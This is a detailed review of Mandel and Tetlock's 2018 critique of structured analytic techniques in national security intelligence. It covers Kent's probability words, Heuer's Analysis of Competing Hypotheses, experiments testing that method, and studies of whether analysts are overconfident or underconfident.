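# Mandel and Tetlock's "Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence"

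## The 2018 paper and the analytic methods it criticises

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* is a four-page article by the psychologists David R. Mandel and Philip E. Tetlock. *Frontiers in Psychology* published it on 21 December 2018 as a Perspective, a format for short pieces of argued opinion. Mandel works at Defence Research and Development Canada, a government research agency. Tetlock, at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, is best known for measuring how well political experts forecast. Mandel and Tetlock propose hypotheses that they think intelligence agencies ought to test, but report no new experiment.

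Mandel and Tetlock write about the intelligence community, meaning a country's government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, and the tradecraft (working methods and standards) that analysts learn there. They argue that a few prominent insiders devised the methods for reducing bias, and that agencies adopted them because they sounded sensible, without checking whether they worked. Some of the methods, they say, may make judgments worse. They therefore recommend that agencies test what they teach, use statistics to correct and combine analysts' probabilities once the analysts have finished, and track how accurate their assessments are. They criticise the general approach rather than going through the techniques one by one, although most of their examples come from a single technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.

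### Sherman Kent and the meaning of "serious possibility"

Analysts have to make judgments because they can rarely observe the answers to the most important questions in intelligence. Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* illustrates this with a briefing about an airfield. The briefing officer can state the runway's length, 10,000 feet, as a fact because a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed it. From the parked aircraft and the layout, the officer can infer with perhaps 90% certainty that the airfield is military. Any statement about whether the country will lengthen the runway and make the field part of its system of strategic bases is close to a guess, since its leaders may not have decided. Kent wrote that inferences and guesses far outnumber facts in the passages that matter most to readers, because states guard most closely what others most want to know about them.

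Sherman Kent was a historian who joined American intelligence during the Second World War. From 1952 to 1967 he chaired the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of the government's joint assessments, the National Intelligence Estimates. In the foreword to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the CIA's historians call his tenure a major formative influence on how the agency prepares these estimates.

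Kent's best-known contribution began with a chance conversation about a March 1951 estimate, which described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, whose staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had spent weeks on the text and agreed on the wording. Each had a different figure in mind, ranging from a 20% chance of an attack (odds of 1:4) to an 80% chance (4:1).

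Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart that tied phrases to numbers. They dropped their first version, which started from eleven phrases, because the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. The second had five grades: "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. Some colleagues pasted it on the wall, but others laughed or objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. David Wark's survey inside the CIA, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that readers broadly agreed on what "probable" and its equivalents meant but disagreed widely about many other expressions.

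### Richards Heuer and the Nosenko case

Richards Heuer spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer before moving to the analytic side of the agency in 1975. He was influenced by the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States. Nosenko claimed to have inside knowledge about an alleged Soviet mole in the CIA and about the Soviet denial of any part in President Kennedy's assassination. For a decade, officers could not agree whether he was genuine or whether the KGB had sent him to deceive them.

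James Bruce, a former CIA analyst who taught a course on deception with Heuer, describes the origin of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*. Heuer first read a case against Nosenko, called the "Thousand Pager" for its length, and found it persuasive. Then he read the reply from the CIA's Office of Security and found that more persuasive still. It bothered him that two opposed arguments, each apparently full of evidence, could both be convincing. He decided that each side had written a lawyer's brief, picking the evidence that suited its conclusion. He thought analysts needed a procedure that compared all the evidence with all the explanations at once, and ACH grew out of that idea. Bruce adds that a graduate of the deception course soon used ACH to show that Libya had faked the loss of a chemical weapons plant in a fire. This was a striking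 success, but it is only one case, and nobody can know what the same analyst would have concluded without ACH.

Mandel and Tetlock use the two histories to show what is wrong with leaving innovation to gifted individuals. Each man worked on a problem he happened to encounter in his job, and neither had advanced training in the science of judgment. They write that Heuer was well read but lacked training in research methods and statistics, so it is no surprise that he never tested ACH in an experiment (he later resisted calls for one). This overstates his lack of training. According to the CIA memorial, Heuer learned new approaches to social science methodology while taking a master's degree in international relations, carried out a quantitative study of Soviet speeches, and ran the agency's Methods and Forecasting Division. None of that was experimental psychology, however, and Mandel and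 Tetlock are right that he did not test his own technique.

### Structured analytic techniques and the ACH matrix

ACH is one of what intelligence agencies call structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce follow a government guide in dividing these techniques by purpose. Analysts use diagnostic techniques to lay out assumptions and arguments so that others can inspect them, contrarian techniques to challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques to generate new scenarios. Besides ACH, the most common techniques include the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down their assumptions and question them, and lists of indicators,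 which are observable signs that analysts agree on in advance and then watch for.

The full ACH procedure has eight steps, but its core is a table, which Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) describe in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top and the items of evidence down the side. No two hypotheses may be true together, and ideally they cover every possibility. The analyst works along each row, rating how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up the negative ratings in each column and ignores the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

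Mandel and colleagues give ratings for two hypotheses and five items of evidence that show what the rule can do. Set out as a matrix, with a line added for the sum of all the ratings, they look like this:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | +2 | +1 |
| Item 4 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of all ratings | +6 | 0 |
| ACH score (negatives only) | −2 | −1 |

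Four of the five items fit A very well, while B has almost nothing in its favour. Item 5 counts against both. B still wins, −1 to −2, because the sum excludes the eight points of support for A.

In probability theory, evidence for a hypothesis and evidence against it both change the odds. Suppose items 1 to 4 are each twice as probable if A is true as if B is true, and item 5 is only a quarter as probable. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable and the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis, the odds on A become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ¼ = 4, or four to one in favour. (ACH ratings do not convert into ratios like these, so the numbers only illustrate the principle.) A method that discards evidence for a hypothesis can therefore reverse the ranking.

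The rationale for the rule is that people tend to collect facts that fit the explanation they already favour, and that these facts often fit rival explanations equally well. But another step of ACH already deals with that. After filling in the matrix, the analyst should remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and then add up the scores again. In the example, the analyst might remove item 3 because it is consistent with both A and B, but this would not change the scores because its ratings were positive. A stricter analyst might also remove item 5 because it is evidence against both, which would leave the hypotheses tied at zero. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the scoring rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. Popper had universal claims in mind, such as "all swans are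 white", which a single black swan refutes. Hardly any single report could refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

### How the techniques became official

For years analysts could choose whether to use structured analytic techniques (SATs). That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, which prompted inquiries and then reforms. Mandel and Tetlock write that the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 "mandated use of SATs". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami repeat the claim, and Stephen Coulthart had read the law the same way in an earlier thesis, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*.

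The wording of the law is looser. In section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, the U.S. Congress told the Director of National Intelligence, a post the Act created, to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" "as appropriate". The section also uses the common name "red-team analysis", which means having someone challenge the information and conclusions in a report. Section 1019 requires someone to be responsible for ensuring that finished reports meet "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Neither section mentions structured techniques, let alone ACH.

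The explicit demand for structured analytic techniques came from inside the intelligence community. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across all the American agencies, was first issued on 21 June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* (2007). It told analysts to "utilize appropriate structured analytic techniques routinely in their analysis". The paper's mistake about the 2004 Act does not weaken its larger argument and if anything supports it, because Congress asked for conclusions to be challenged and intelligence officials chose these techniques as the way to do it.

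Mandel and Tetlock quote the second version of the directive, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued on 2 January 2015. Under it, analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", to which Mandel and Tetlock add "by which they mean SATs". This is an interpretation, since the phrase "structured analytic techniques" no longer appeared in the text. The directive still called for "analysis of alternatives", defined as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses, but analysts could meet that standard with or without ACH. Even so, the interpretation is a fair account of practice, given how agencies trained people. In a March 2008 primer, the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, was already presenting the techniques as ways to "mitigate bias and mindset", while letting analysts choose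 the ones that suited their subject.

The 2015 directive also ties terms for likelihood to seven numerical bands, which Kent had given up on doing. For example, "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%.

ODNI has amended the directive since 2015 but has not rewritten the passage on bias, so the sentence that Mandel and Tetlock quoted remains in force. One amendment, made after August 2022, concerns the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about politicisation and lost objectivity. Another requires agency heads to train analysts in the standards every year, so more analysts now have to study the quoted sentence annually. Congress had called for this training in a law of December 2022, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*.

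Analysts did not always use the techniques, despite their official status. In a December 2009 talk, *The Evolution of Structured Analytic Techniques*, Heuer (2010) complained that the National Intelligence Council, which by then produced the national estimates, was not using them on the sort of project that called for them. Artner and colleagues later examined a small sample of finished reports from three American agencies and found that only a minority used any of the techniques. The paper's criticism therefore applies more directly to what analysts learn than to everything they write.

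Other countries also adopted the approach. Britain made similar reforms after Lord Butler's 2004 review of its intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, and a 2013 British defence handbook teaches ACH. Mandel and Tetlock explain the spread by what sociologists call institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. They argue that influential people in the most powerful organisation endorsed the techniques, and others did not want to fall behind accepted best practice. Allied services also have to work together, which favours shared methods even when others would be better. This explanation is plausible, but they assert it without testing it. The British and American reforms responded to much the same failure over Iraq, so some of the resemblance may come from that failure rather than from imitation.

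### Bias, noise, calibration and coherence

The paper's argument depends on distinguishing kinds of error that the language of tradecraft tends to conflate. Bias is consistent error in one direction. If the evidence warrants a probability of 70% and three analysts say 80%, 85% and 90%, all three are too high, by 15 points on average. Noise is unsystematic variation between judgments of the same evidence, whether by different people or by one person at different times. If the three analysts instead say 50%, 70% and 90%, they have no bias as a group because their average is right, but a policymaker who hears from only one of them may get an estimate that is 20 points off. Kent's colleagues, whose answers ranged from 20% to 80%, are a real example of noise.

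Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so measuring it takes many judgments. An analyst is well calibrated at 80% if about 80 of every 100 events they give that probability happen. If only 60 happen, the analyst was overconfident. If 95 happen, the analyst was underconfident and should have given probabilities further from 50%.

Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability, and one can check it without waiting to see what happens. Probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes must sum to 1 (the unitarity rule), so an analyst who gives 50%, 40% and 30% to the only three possible results of an election has made an error, whoever wins. The probability of an event must also equal the sum of the probabilities of its separate parts (additivity). If two rival factions have a 20% and a 15% chance of seizing power, the chance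 that one of them does is 35%. Coherent judgments can still be wrong. Someone who puts the probability of a coup in Switzerland at 90% and of no coup at 10% has broken neither rule, but the estimate for a coup is far too high.

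## Whether the methods were tested, and what the tests found

Mandel and Tetlock say that "most good ideas still fail" when someone tests them rigorously, but that intelligence agencies behaved as though the opposite were true. Mandel calls this the goodness heuristic, which means treating an idea as good because it looks good, without testing it. For example, an official might see how a new technique ought to reduce analysts' bias and add it to the training course. If most promising ideas fail, that official will usually be wrong. Mandel and Tetlock conclude that nobody should assume an untested technique is better than nothing.

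Mandel and Tetlock give no figure or reference for the first premise. Even if it is true, many ideas fail because they make no difference, and a technique that makes no difference only wastes time. To argue that a technique may be worse than nothing, they need to explain how it could do harm. They suggest that following the steps could interrupt sound reasoning about the subject or make analysts overconfident in their conclusions. Managers might also come to believe that they have dealt with bias and stop looking for better remedies.

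Mandel and Tetlock also object to the word "nothing". Analysts who use no official technique can still reason carefully, so the alternative to ACH is not pure intuition. Analysts who use ACH probably still rely on intuition when they decide what to write in each cell of the matrix.

### Heuer's appeal to common sense

In an online discussion of the International Association for Intelligence Education, some people suggested testing ACH experimentally. Mandel and Tetlock quote Heuer's reply of 15 August 2010. He asked whether common sense was not enough to establish that assessing the inconsistency of evidence generally improves analysis, and that starting from a set of hypotheses works better on average than weighing the pros and cons of one. He also doubted that a good experiment was feasible. If a test did not copy exactly how analysts use ACH, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick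 with my common sense judgment".

Common sense is a better guide to the second point than to the first. Considering alternatives does seem to help. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, cite a 1984 experiment on a similar technique, in which people became less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would respond if the evidence pointed the other way. But ACH does more than assess inconsistency, and few people would notice the flaw in its scoring rule just by asking whether the method sounds sensible. The Nosenko case should have made Heuer wary of trusting whatever sounds convincing. Mandel and Tetlock see his stance as an example of the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias more easily in others than in oneself.

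Heuer had a stronger point about realism, since a puzzle that one person solves in an afternoon differs in many ways from a question that a team studies for months using secret reports. However, no experiment could copy the real work exactly, so his demand for realism would let him dismiss any unwelcome result. He did not hold his own evidence, which came from experience and individual cases, to a similar standard. The agencies could have run more realistic trials themselves, but nobody had that job. According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer said in 2009 that no part of the American intelligence community had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically.

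### The 2018 experiment with British analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran an experiment of the kind Heuer doubted, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. On average, the analysts were 28 years old and had done the job for 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take the organisation's half-day course in ACH and then apply its eight steps to a problem. The other 25 worked on the same problem using any method they liked, and took the course afterwards.

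In the problem, a man had been captured in an imaginary region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. Analysts read how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe (for instance, 90% of the Conda but only 10% of the Bango were under 40). They also read which characteristics the captive had, based on answers they could trust because he had taken a truth serum. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe, that he was hostile (Acanda or Conda) and that he was friendly (Bango or Dengo). Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities using evidence, gives 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda if the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe.

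The table compares the two groups. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if ACH had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below .05.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four tribe probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | .13 |
| Excess of the tribe probabilities over those for hostile and friendly (should be 0) | 0.82 | 0.56 | .08 |
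| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 | .14 |
| Share of error due to excess total probability | 73% | 50% | .04 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | .29 | .24 | .78 |
| Correlation with the true usefulness of the cues | .68 | .17 | <.001 |

Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that summed to far more than 1. They also gave the separate tribes more probability than the categories "hostile" and "friendly", which contain the same people. Psychologists call this tendency to assign more total probability to the parts of an event than to the whole event the unpacking effect. The analysts' probabilities for hostile and friendly summed to 0.95 with ACH and 0.98 without, much closer to the correct total of 1.

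Mandel and Tetlock overstate this result in the *Frontiers* paper. They write that the analysts who used ACH were "significantly more susceptible" to unpacking effects than the others. The ACH group did have larger unpacking effects, but neither direct comparison was significant (p = .13 and .08). The significant result was that a larger share of the ACH group's inaccuracy came from giving probabilities that summed to more than 1, and so were too high on average (p = .04). The researchers also made several comparisons, so one of them could have fallen below .05 by chance.

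The difference in accuracy was not significant either. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the probabilities analysts gave and the correct ones, was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. With 25 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.8 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the observed difference was roughly half that. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 percentage points in favor of ACH to 11 against it. The experiment therefore does not establish that ACH made analysts less accurate, but it is evidence against a large benefit on this kind of problem.

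Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of about 0.13, lower than the average in either group. Much of the error came from analysts giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which is little evidence of whether they favoured the right tribe. ACH is mainly meant to rank hypotheses, so the correlation with the correct ranking is a fairer test, and the two groups did about equally badly on it. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' answers contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, which made any effect of ACH harder to detect.

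ACH did help analysts judge the evidence. The researchers asked analysts how useful each cue was and compared the ratings with how much knowing that cue improves the chance of picking the right tribe. The ACH group's ratings matched far better, perhaps because the method makes analysts compare each item with every hypothesis before moving on to the next. Yet ACH users who rated the cues well made barely smaller errors than those who rated them badly (a correlation of −.10), whereas the link was stronger in the other group (−.42). One explanation Mandel and colleagues offer is that the crude scoring rule wastes what analysts have learned about the evidence. They had not predicted this pattern and call for a replication, which is sensible because the two correlations do not differ significantly (a standard test gives p of about .25).

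Dhami and colleagues later examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so their paper adds detail about the experiment but is not an independent trial. Nine of the 25 ACH users (36%) picked the Conda as the most likely tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Only five ACH users relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been trained to do, while 19 also added up supporting evidence. Nine ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, which is what matters to an agency that runs such courses, but it did not test the full method.

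The "no ACH" comparison group also had some structure to follow. The researchers asked these analysts to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most informative evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of the 25 drew a matrix of their own. If ACH helps mainly by making people consider several explanations, these analysts may already have had much of the benefit.

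The problem also exposed a weakness of ACH, which has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before one looks at the evidence. Only three ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 people in the other group. The 12 cues alone slightly favour the Acanda, at 36% against 33% for the Conda, so someone who weighed every cue perfectly but forgot that the Acanda were only 5% of the population would have chosen the wrong tribe. ACH might have looked better with tribes of equal size, but real analysts have to deal with possibilities that are not equally common.

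### Other experiments on ACH

An early study by Robert Folker, a master sergeant, had given defenders of structured methods some encouragement. Folker wanted to know whether intelligence analysis was an art or a science. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he argued that if it was an art, agencies should identify the analysts with the best records and develop their expertise, and if it was a science, they should train analysts to choose among scientific methods. He published his results in 2000. According to Artner and colleagues' summary, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other.

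Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested 24 professionals for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Half of them had experience of intelligence analysis. Participants received evidence in stages, with the later evidence supporting a hypothesis that the earlier evidence had counted against. The researchers measured how closely people's confidence in their first hypothesis matched the support they saw for it in later evidence. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced this bias among people without intelligence experience but not among those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. ACH did not seem to make people more willing to change their minds. The results are quite uncertain because there were so few participants and some in the comparison group already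 knew ACH.

In 2019 Martha Whitesmith published a test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias and serial position effects (the effects of the order of evidence on how much weight people give it). The test did not show an overall benefit from ACH. Its participants were seven members of British intelligence and 39 people from King's College London, according to a reader's notes on Hypothesis (2024), a website for annotating documents.

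Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into separate judgments. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them handle correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. The Bayesian method's failure shows that a technique with a sound mathematical basis may not help the people who use it. The participants in this experiment and a related one that Karvetski and Mandel published the same year were members of the Canadian public, 147 in one and 227 in the other.

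In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and Mandel found seven articles describing six experiments. They concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for the quality of judgment and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. They advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory.

Mandel co-wrote the review and four of the seven articles, and those four cover three of the six experiments. Mandel and Tetlock say that independent groups of researchers should compete to test an idea, and by that standard the evidence on ACH is still thin. Lehner's group ran one of the other three experiments, Whitesmith ran another, and in the third, 191 people from Dutch and Belgian law faculties evaluated a legal case. None of these three established an overall benefit either, so the lack of support for ACH does not depend only on Mandel's experiments.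 But only 69 participants across all six experiments had a background in intelligence, and 50 of them were the British analysts in the 2018 experiment.

### Replies from defenders of the techniques

Stephen Coulthart drew a much more favourable conclusion from the earlier research. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, he reported "moderate to strong evidence" for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone deliberately argues against the prevailing view. In a 2017 article he wrote that ACH had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues replied that the studies of ACH were too small, often lacked a proper comparison group and rarely measured the accuracy of people's probabilities. They also pointed out that Lehner's group had found a benefit only among non-analysts.

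This reply is convincing about ACH, and one of Coulthart's own findings counts against the method. ACH's scoring rule gives priority to evidence against a hypothesis, but Coulthart concluded that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence of that kind, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this.

The case for the other two techniques, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, is better. Both have some support from experiments, mostly on groups outside intelligence. But Coulthart found that working face to face made people less creative, which suggests that analysts should think of ideas separately before they meet. Artner and colleagues mention studies in which devil's advocacy did not get people to really re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view. Still, most of the experimental evidence against structured techniques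 concerns ACH.

Artner and colleagues read 63 finished reports from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of structured techniques in 18: six of 29 CIA assessments, four of 14 National Intelligence Council products and eight of 20 in a mixed sample from the CIA and the DIA. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. The others tended to assume that current trends would continue, though the reviewers thought many of them were also very good.

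This helps readers who have to plan for surprises, but it follows almost directly from the techniques used. Ten of the 18 reports contained alternative scenarios, and a report that sets out several scenarios necessarily covers several outcomes. None of the 18 visibly used ACH. The reviewers did not examine accuracy, and they warned that their sample was too small for general conclusions.

Covering more outcomes may even reduce accuracy. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments in Tetlock's 2005 book in which developing scenarios made people's predictions worse. Heuer and Randolph Pherson answered that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a fair defense of scenarios, but it is less useful for defending ACH, which is meant to find the most likely hypothesis.

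Some practitioners similarly argue that the main benefit of the techniques as a whole is insight, meaning a new way of understanding a problem, and they do not expect a technique to replace expertise. The experiments on ACH mostly measured bias, coherence and accuracy, so they do not refute this argument. But the agencies officially promote the techniques as a remedy for bias, and the claim about insight needs testing too. One test would be to have experts rate hypotheses without knowing how the analysts produced them.

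Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on AI language models in *Before the Action*. They let 15 models choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, when forming hypotheses about 988 cases. With the techniques, changes in the hypotheses' ratings ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were about 365 points apart. An AI judge compared the quality of the hypotheses, so the results do not measure forecasting accuracy, and they may not carry over to human analysts.

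How the techniques are taught could also affect the results. In *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, Borg and Gustafson (2025) argue that researchers often overlook differences in teaching between countries and so get a distorted picture of how well the techniques work. Americans treat them as separate tools, while Europeans tend to teach them as part of a broader method. Borg and Gustafson think analysts do better when they use the techniques creatively and together. Their evidence comes from the experiences of Norwegian specialists, feedback from Ukrainian officers and research within British intelligence, not from a controlled comparison. Their argument is a good reason not to generalise from one half-day course in Britain, but it does not show that a longer or broader course would make analysts more accurate.

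Heuer's complaint about realism also applies to the 2018 experiment. Mandel and colleagues agree that analysts seldom receive exact percentages, reliable sources and a complete list of hypotheses. They answer that real problems are harder, and see no reason why ACH should help with those if it does not help with an easy one. This does not quite follow, because the experiment removed some of the difficulties that ACH is supposed to help with. The analysts did not have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and the truth serum ruled out deception, the problem that led Heuer to develop the method. They also had only 12 items of evidence, whereas the American government's 2009 primer recommends ACH for large amounts of data. (Mandel and colleagues note that the primer cites no evidence for this.)

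Analysts also often use the techniques in groups, but most of the experiments tested people working alone. Dhami and colleagues describe one exception from 2008, in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. All nine groups showed confirmation bias, but the experiment had no comparison group working without ACH. Artner and colleagues propose a more realistic experiment that would compare the accuracy of conclusions reached by analysts using a technique with those of a similar group not using it.

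## How warnings about bias and loosely defined steps could reduce accuracy

The experiments on ACH concern a single technique, but Mandel and Tetlock also criticize the approach as a whole. They argue that training warns analysts about errors in one direction but not the other. They also argue that it does not address noise, which procedures with many loosely defined steps may increase.

### Warnings against overconfidence

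Many biases have an opposite, and advice that corrects one can make the other worse. According to Mandel and Tetlock, intelligence organizations train analysts to be less overconfident without first measuring whether they are overconfident, and virtually ignore underconfidence.

Suppose two analysts judge a long series of events, 80% of which happen. One always gives a probability of 70% and the other 90%, so each is 10 points off. After a warning about overconfidence, both move five points towards 50%. The underconfident analyst now says 65% and is 15 points off, while the overconfident one says 85% and is 5 points off. Their average falls from 80%, which was correct, to 75%.

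Researchers often measure such changes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), where lower is better. Both analysts start with a score of 0.17. The warning worsens the cautious analyst's score to 0.1825 and improves the bold one's to 0.1625, so their average score is slightly worse.

Mandel and Tetlock predict that general warnings about bias will mostly change what analysts report, not how well they think. An analyst writes "almost certain" only when the evidence seems strong enough. After a warning, the analyst might just require stronger evidence and write "likely" more often. This would make well-founded judgments more cautious along with weak ones, and policymakers would learn less from both. A warning that worked as intended would make the analyst re-examine the evidence and lower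 confidence only where the evidence was weak.

They base this prediction on research into accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others. People who expect blame for one kind of mistake can protect themselves by making more of the opposite kind. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, mention a similar pattern, "accountability ping-pong", in which agencies react to criticism by changing how willing they are to risk false alarms or missed threats. But they also cite experiments in which accountability made people process information more deeply and reduced their overconfidence in predicting personality. The research therefore makes a shift in threshold plausible, but does not rule out other effects of warnings.

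Kelly and Mandel (2024) came close to testing the prediction directly in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They gave 70 Canadian analysts a three- to four-hour commercial course with repeated feedback and advice such as assuming that one's answer is wrong and asking why. Before and after the course, the analysts judged whether statements about city populations were true, rating their confidence from 50% to 100%, and gave population ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

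Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges, which were too narrow, but underconfident about the true-or-false statements. The course made them less confident on both tasks, which greatly reduced their overconfidence about the ranges but worsened their underconfidence about the statements. Their accuracy on the statements also fell, from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other, which counts against the idea that they had learned a general skill of judging how sure to be.

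The study had no untrained comparison group and asked about city populations rather than intelligence problems. The course also spent much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, so a more balanced one might work better. Still, the results are good evidence for Mandel and Tetlock's prediction. An agency could miss the problem and call the course a success if it looked only at the average gap between confidence and accuracy across both tasks, which fell from 33 to 19 percentage points.

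### Whether analysts are overconfident or underconfident

Mandel and Tetlock's main evidence that analysts can be underconfident comes from Mandel and Barnes, who scored 1,514 forecasts made for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain", in internal versions of their reports. The forecasts were very good, with 94% on the right side of 50%. The calibration index, which averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, was 0.016, where zero is perfect. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points.

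Most of this error was underconfidence. The probabilities were on average 7.6 points too close to 50%, with a 99% confidence interval from 7.0 to 8.2. That interval is probably too narrow, since only 15 analysts made all the forecasts and each analyst's errors are likely to be similar.

The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers. However, few of the analysts' forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply choosing the middle of the scale. Mandel gave a simpler explanation in the magazine Policy Options, which is that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. This cannot fully explain the underconfidence, because the analysts were less accurate on the harder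 questions and yet more underconfident. Neither explanation depends on training in bias having made the analysts cautious, and the study did not examine whether it had.

The result also held for forecasts without numbers. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and were able to score 2,013 after converting words such as "likely" into probabilities. These forecasts were again very well calibrated but underconfident. Easy topics did not seem to explain the good results, because the reports' most authoritative judgments were as accurate as the rest. Later analyses of the Canadian data also found significant underconfidence.

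Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the reverse in surveys of 1,894 national security officials, who made 63,130 judgments. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

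The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Mandel and Barnes (2014) | Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 analysts in one Canadian unit, all working on the Middle East and Africa | Military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, 73% of them military |
| Questions | Forecasts the analysts chose to make in their own field | 30 to 40 statements per survey on many subjects, mostly about current facts |
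| Preparation | Research, consultation and review by a manager | Quick individual answers |
| Scoring | Outside experts decided what had happened, and the main analysis left out unclear cases | Comparison with known facts or later events |

Preparation and the choice of questions are more likely explanations than the difference between facts and forecasts, because Friedman's officials were even more overconfident when they made forecasts. They were also overconfident when they answered in words. The Canadian analysts could leave out events about which they had nothing useful to say, whereas the officials had to answer the survey's questions. About 20% of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were too vague to score as clearly right or wrong. Including them as partial or unknown outcomes worsened the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good.

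Friedman says the surveys measure intuition, not the output of a structured analytic process, but argues that first impressions can influence later analysis and that officials often have no time to go beyond them. Friedman also reviews studies of real American assessments, and the findings are mixed. In one study, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over the years. In another, 99 forecasts by intelligence analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

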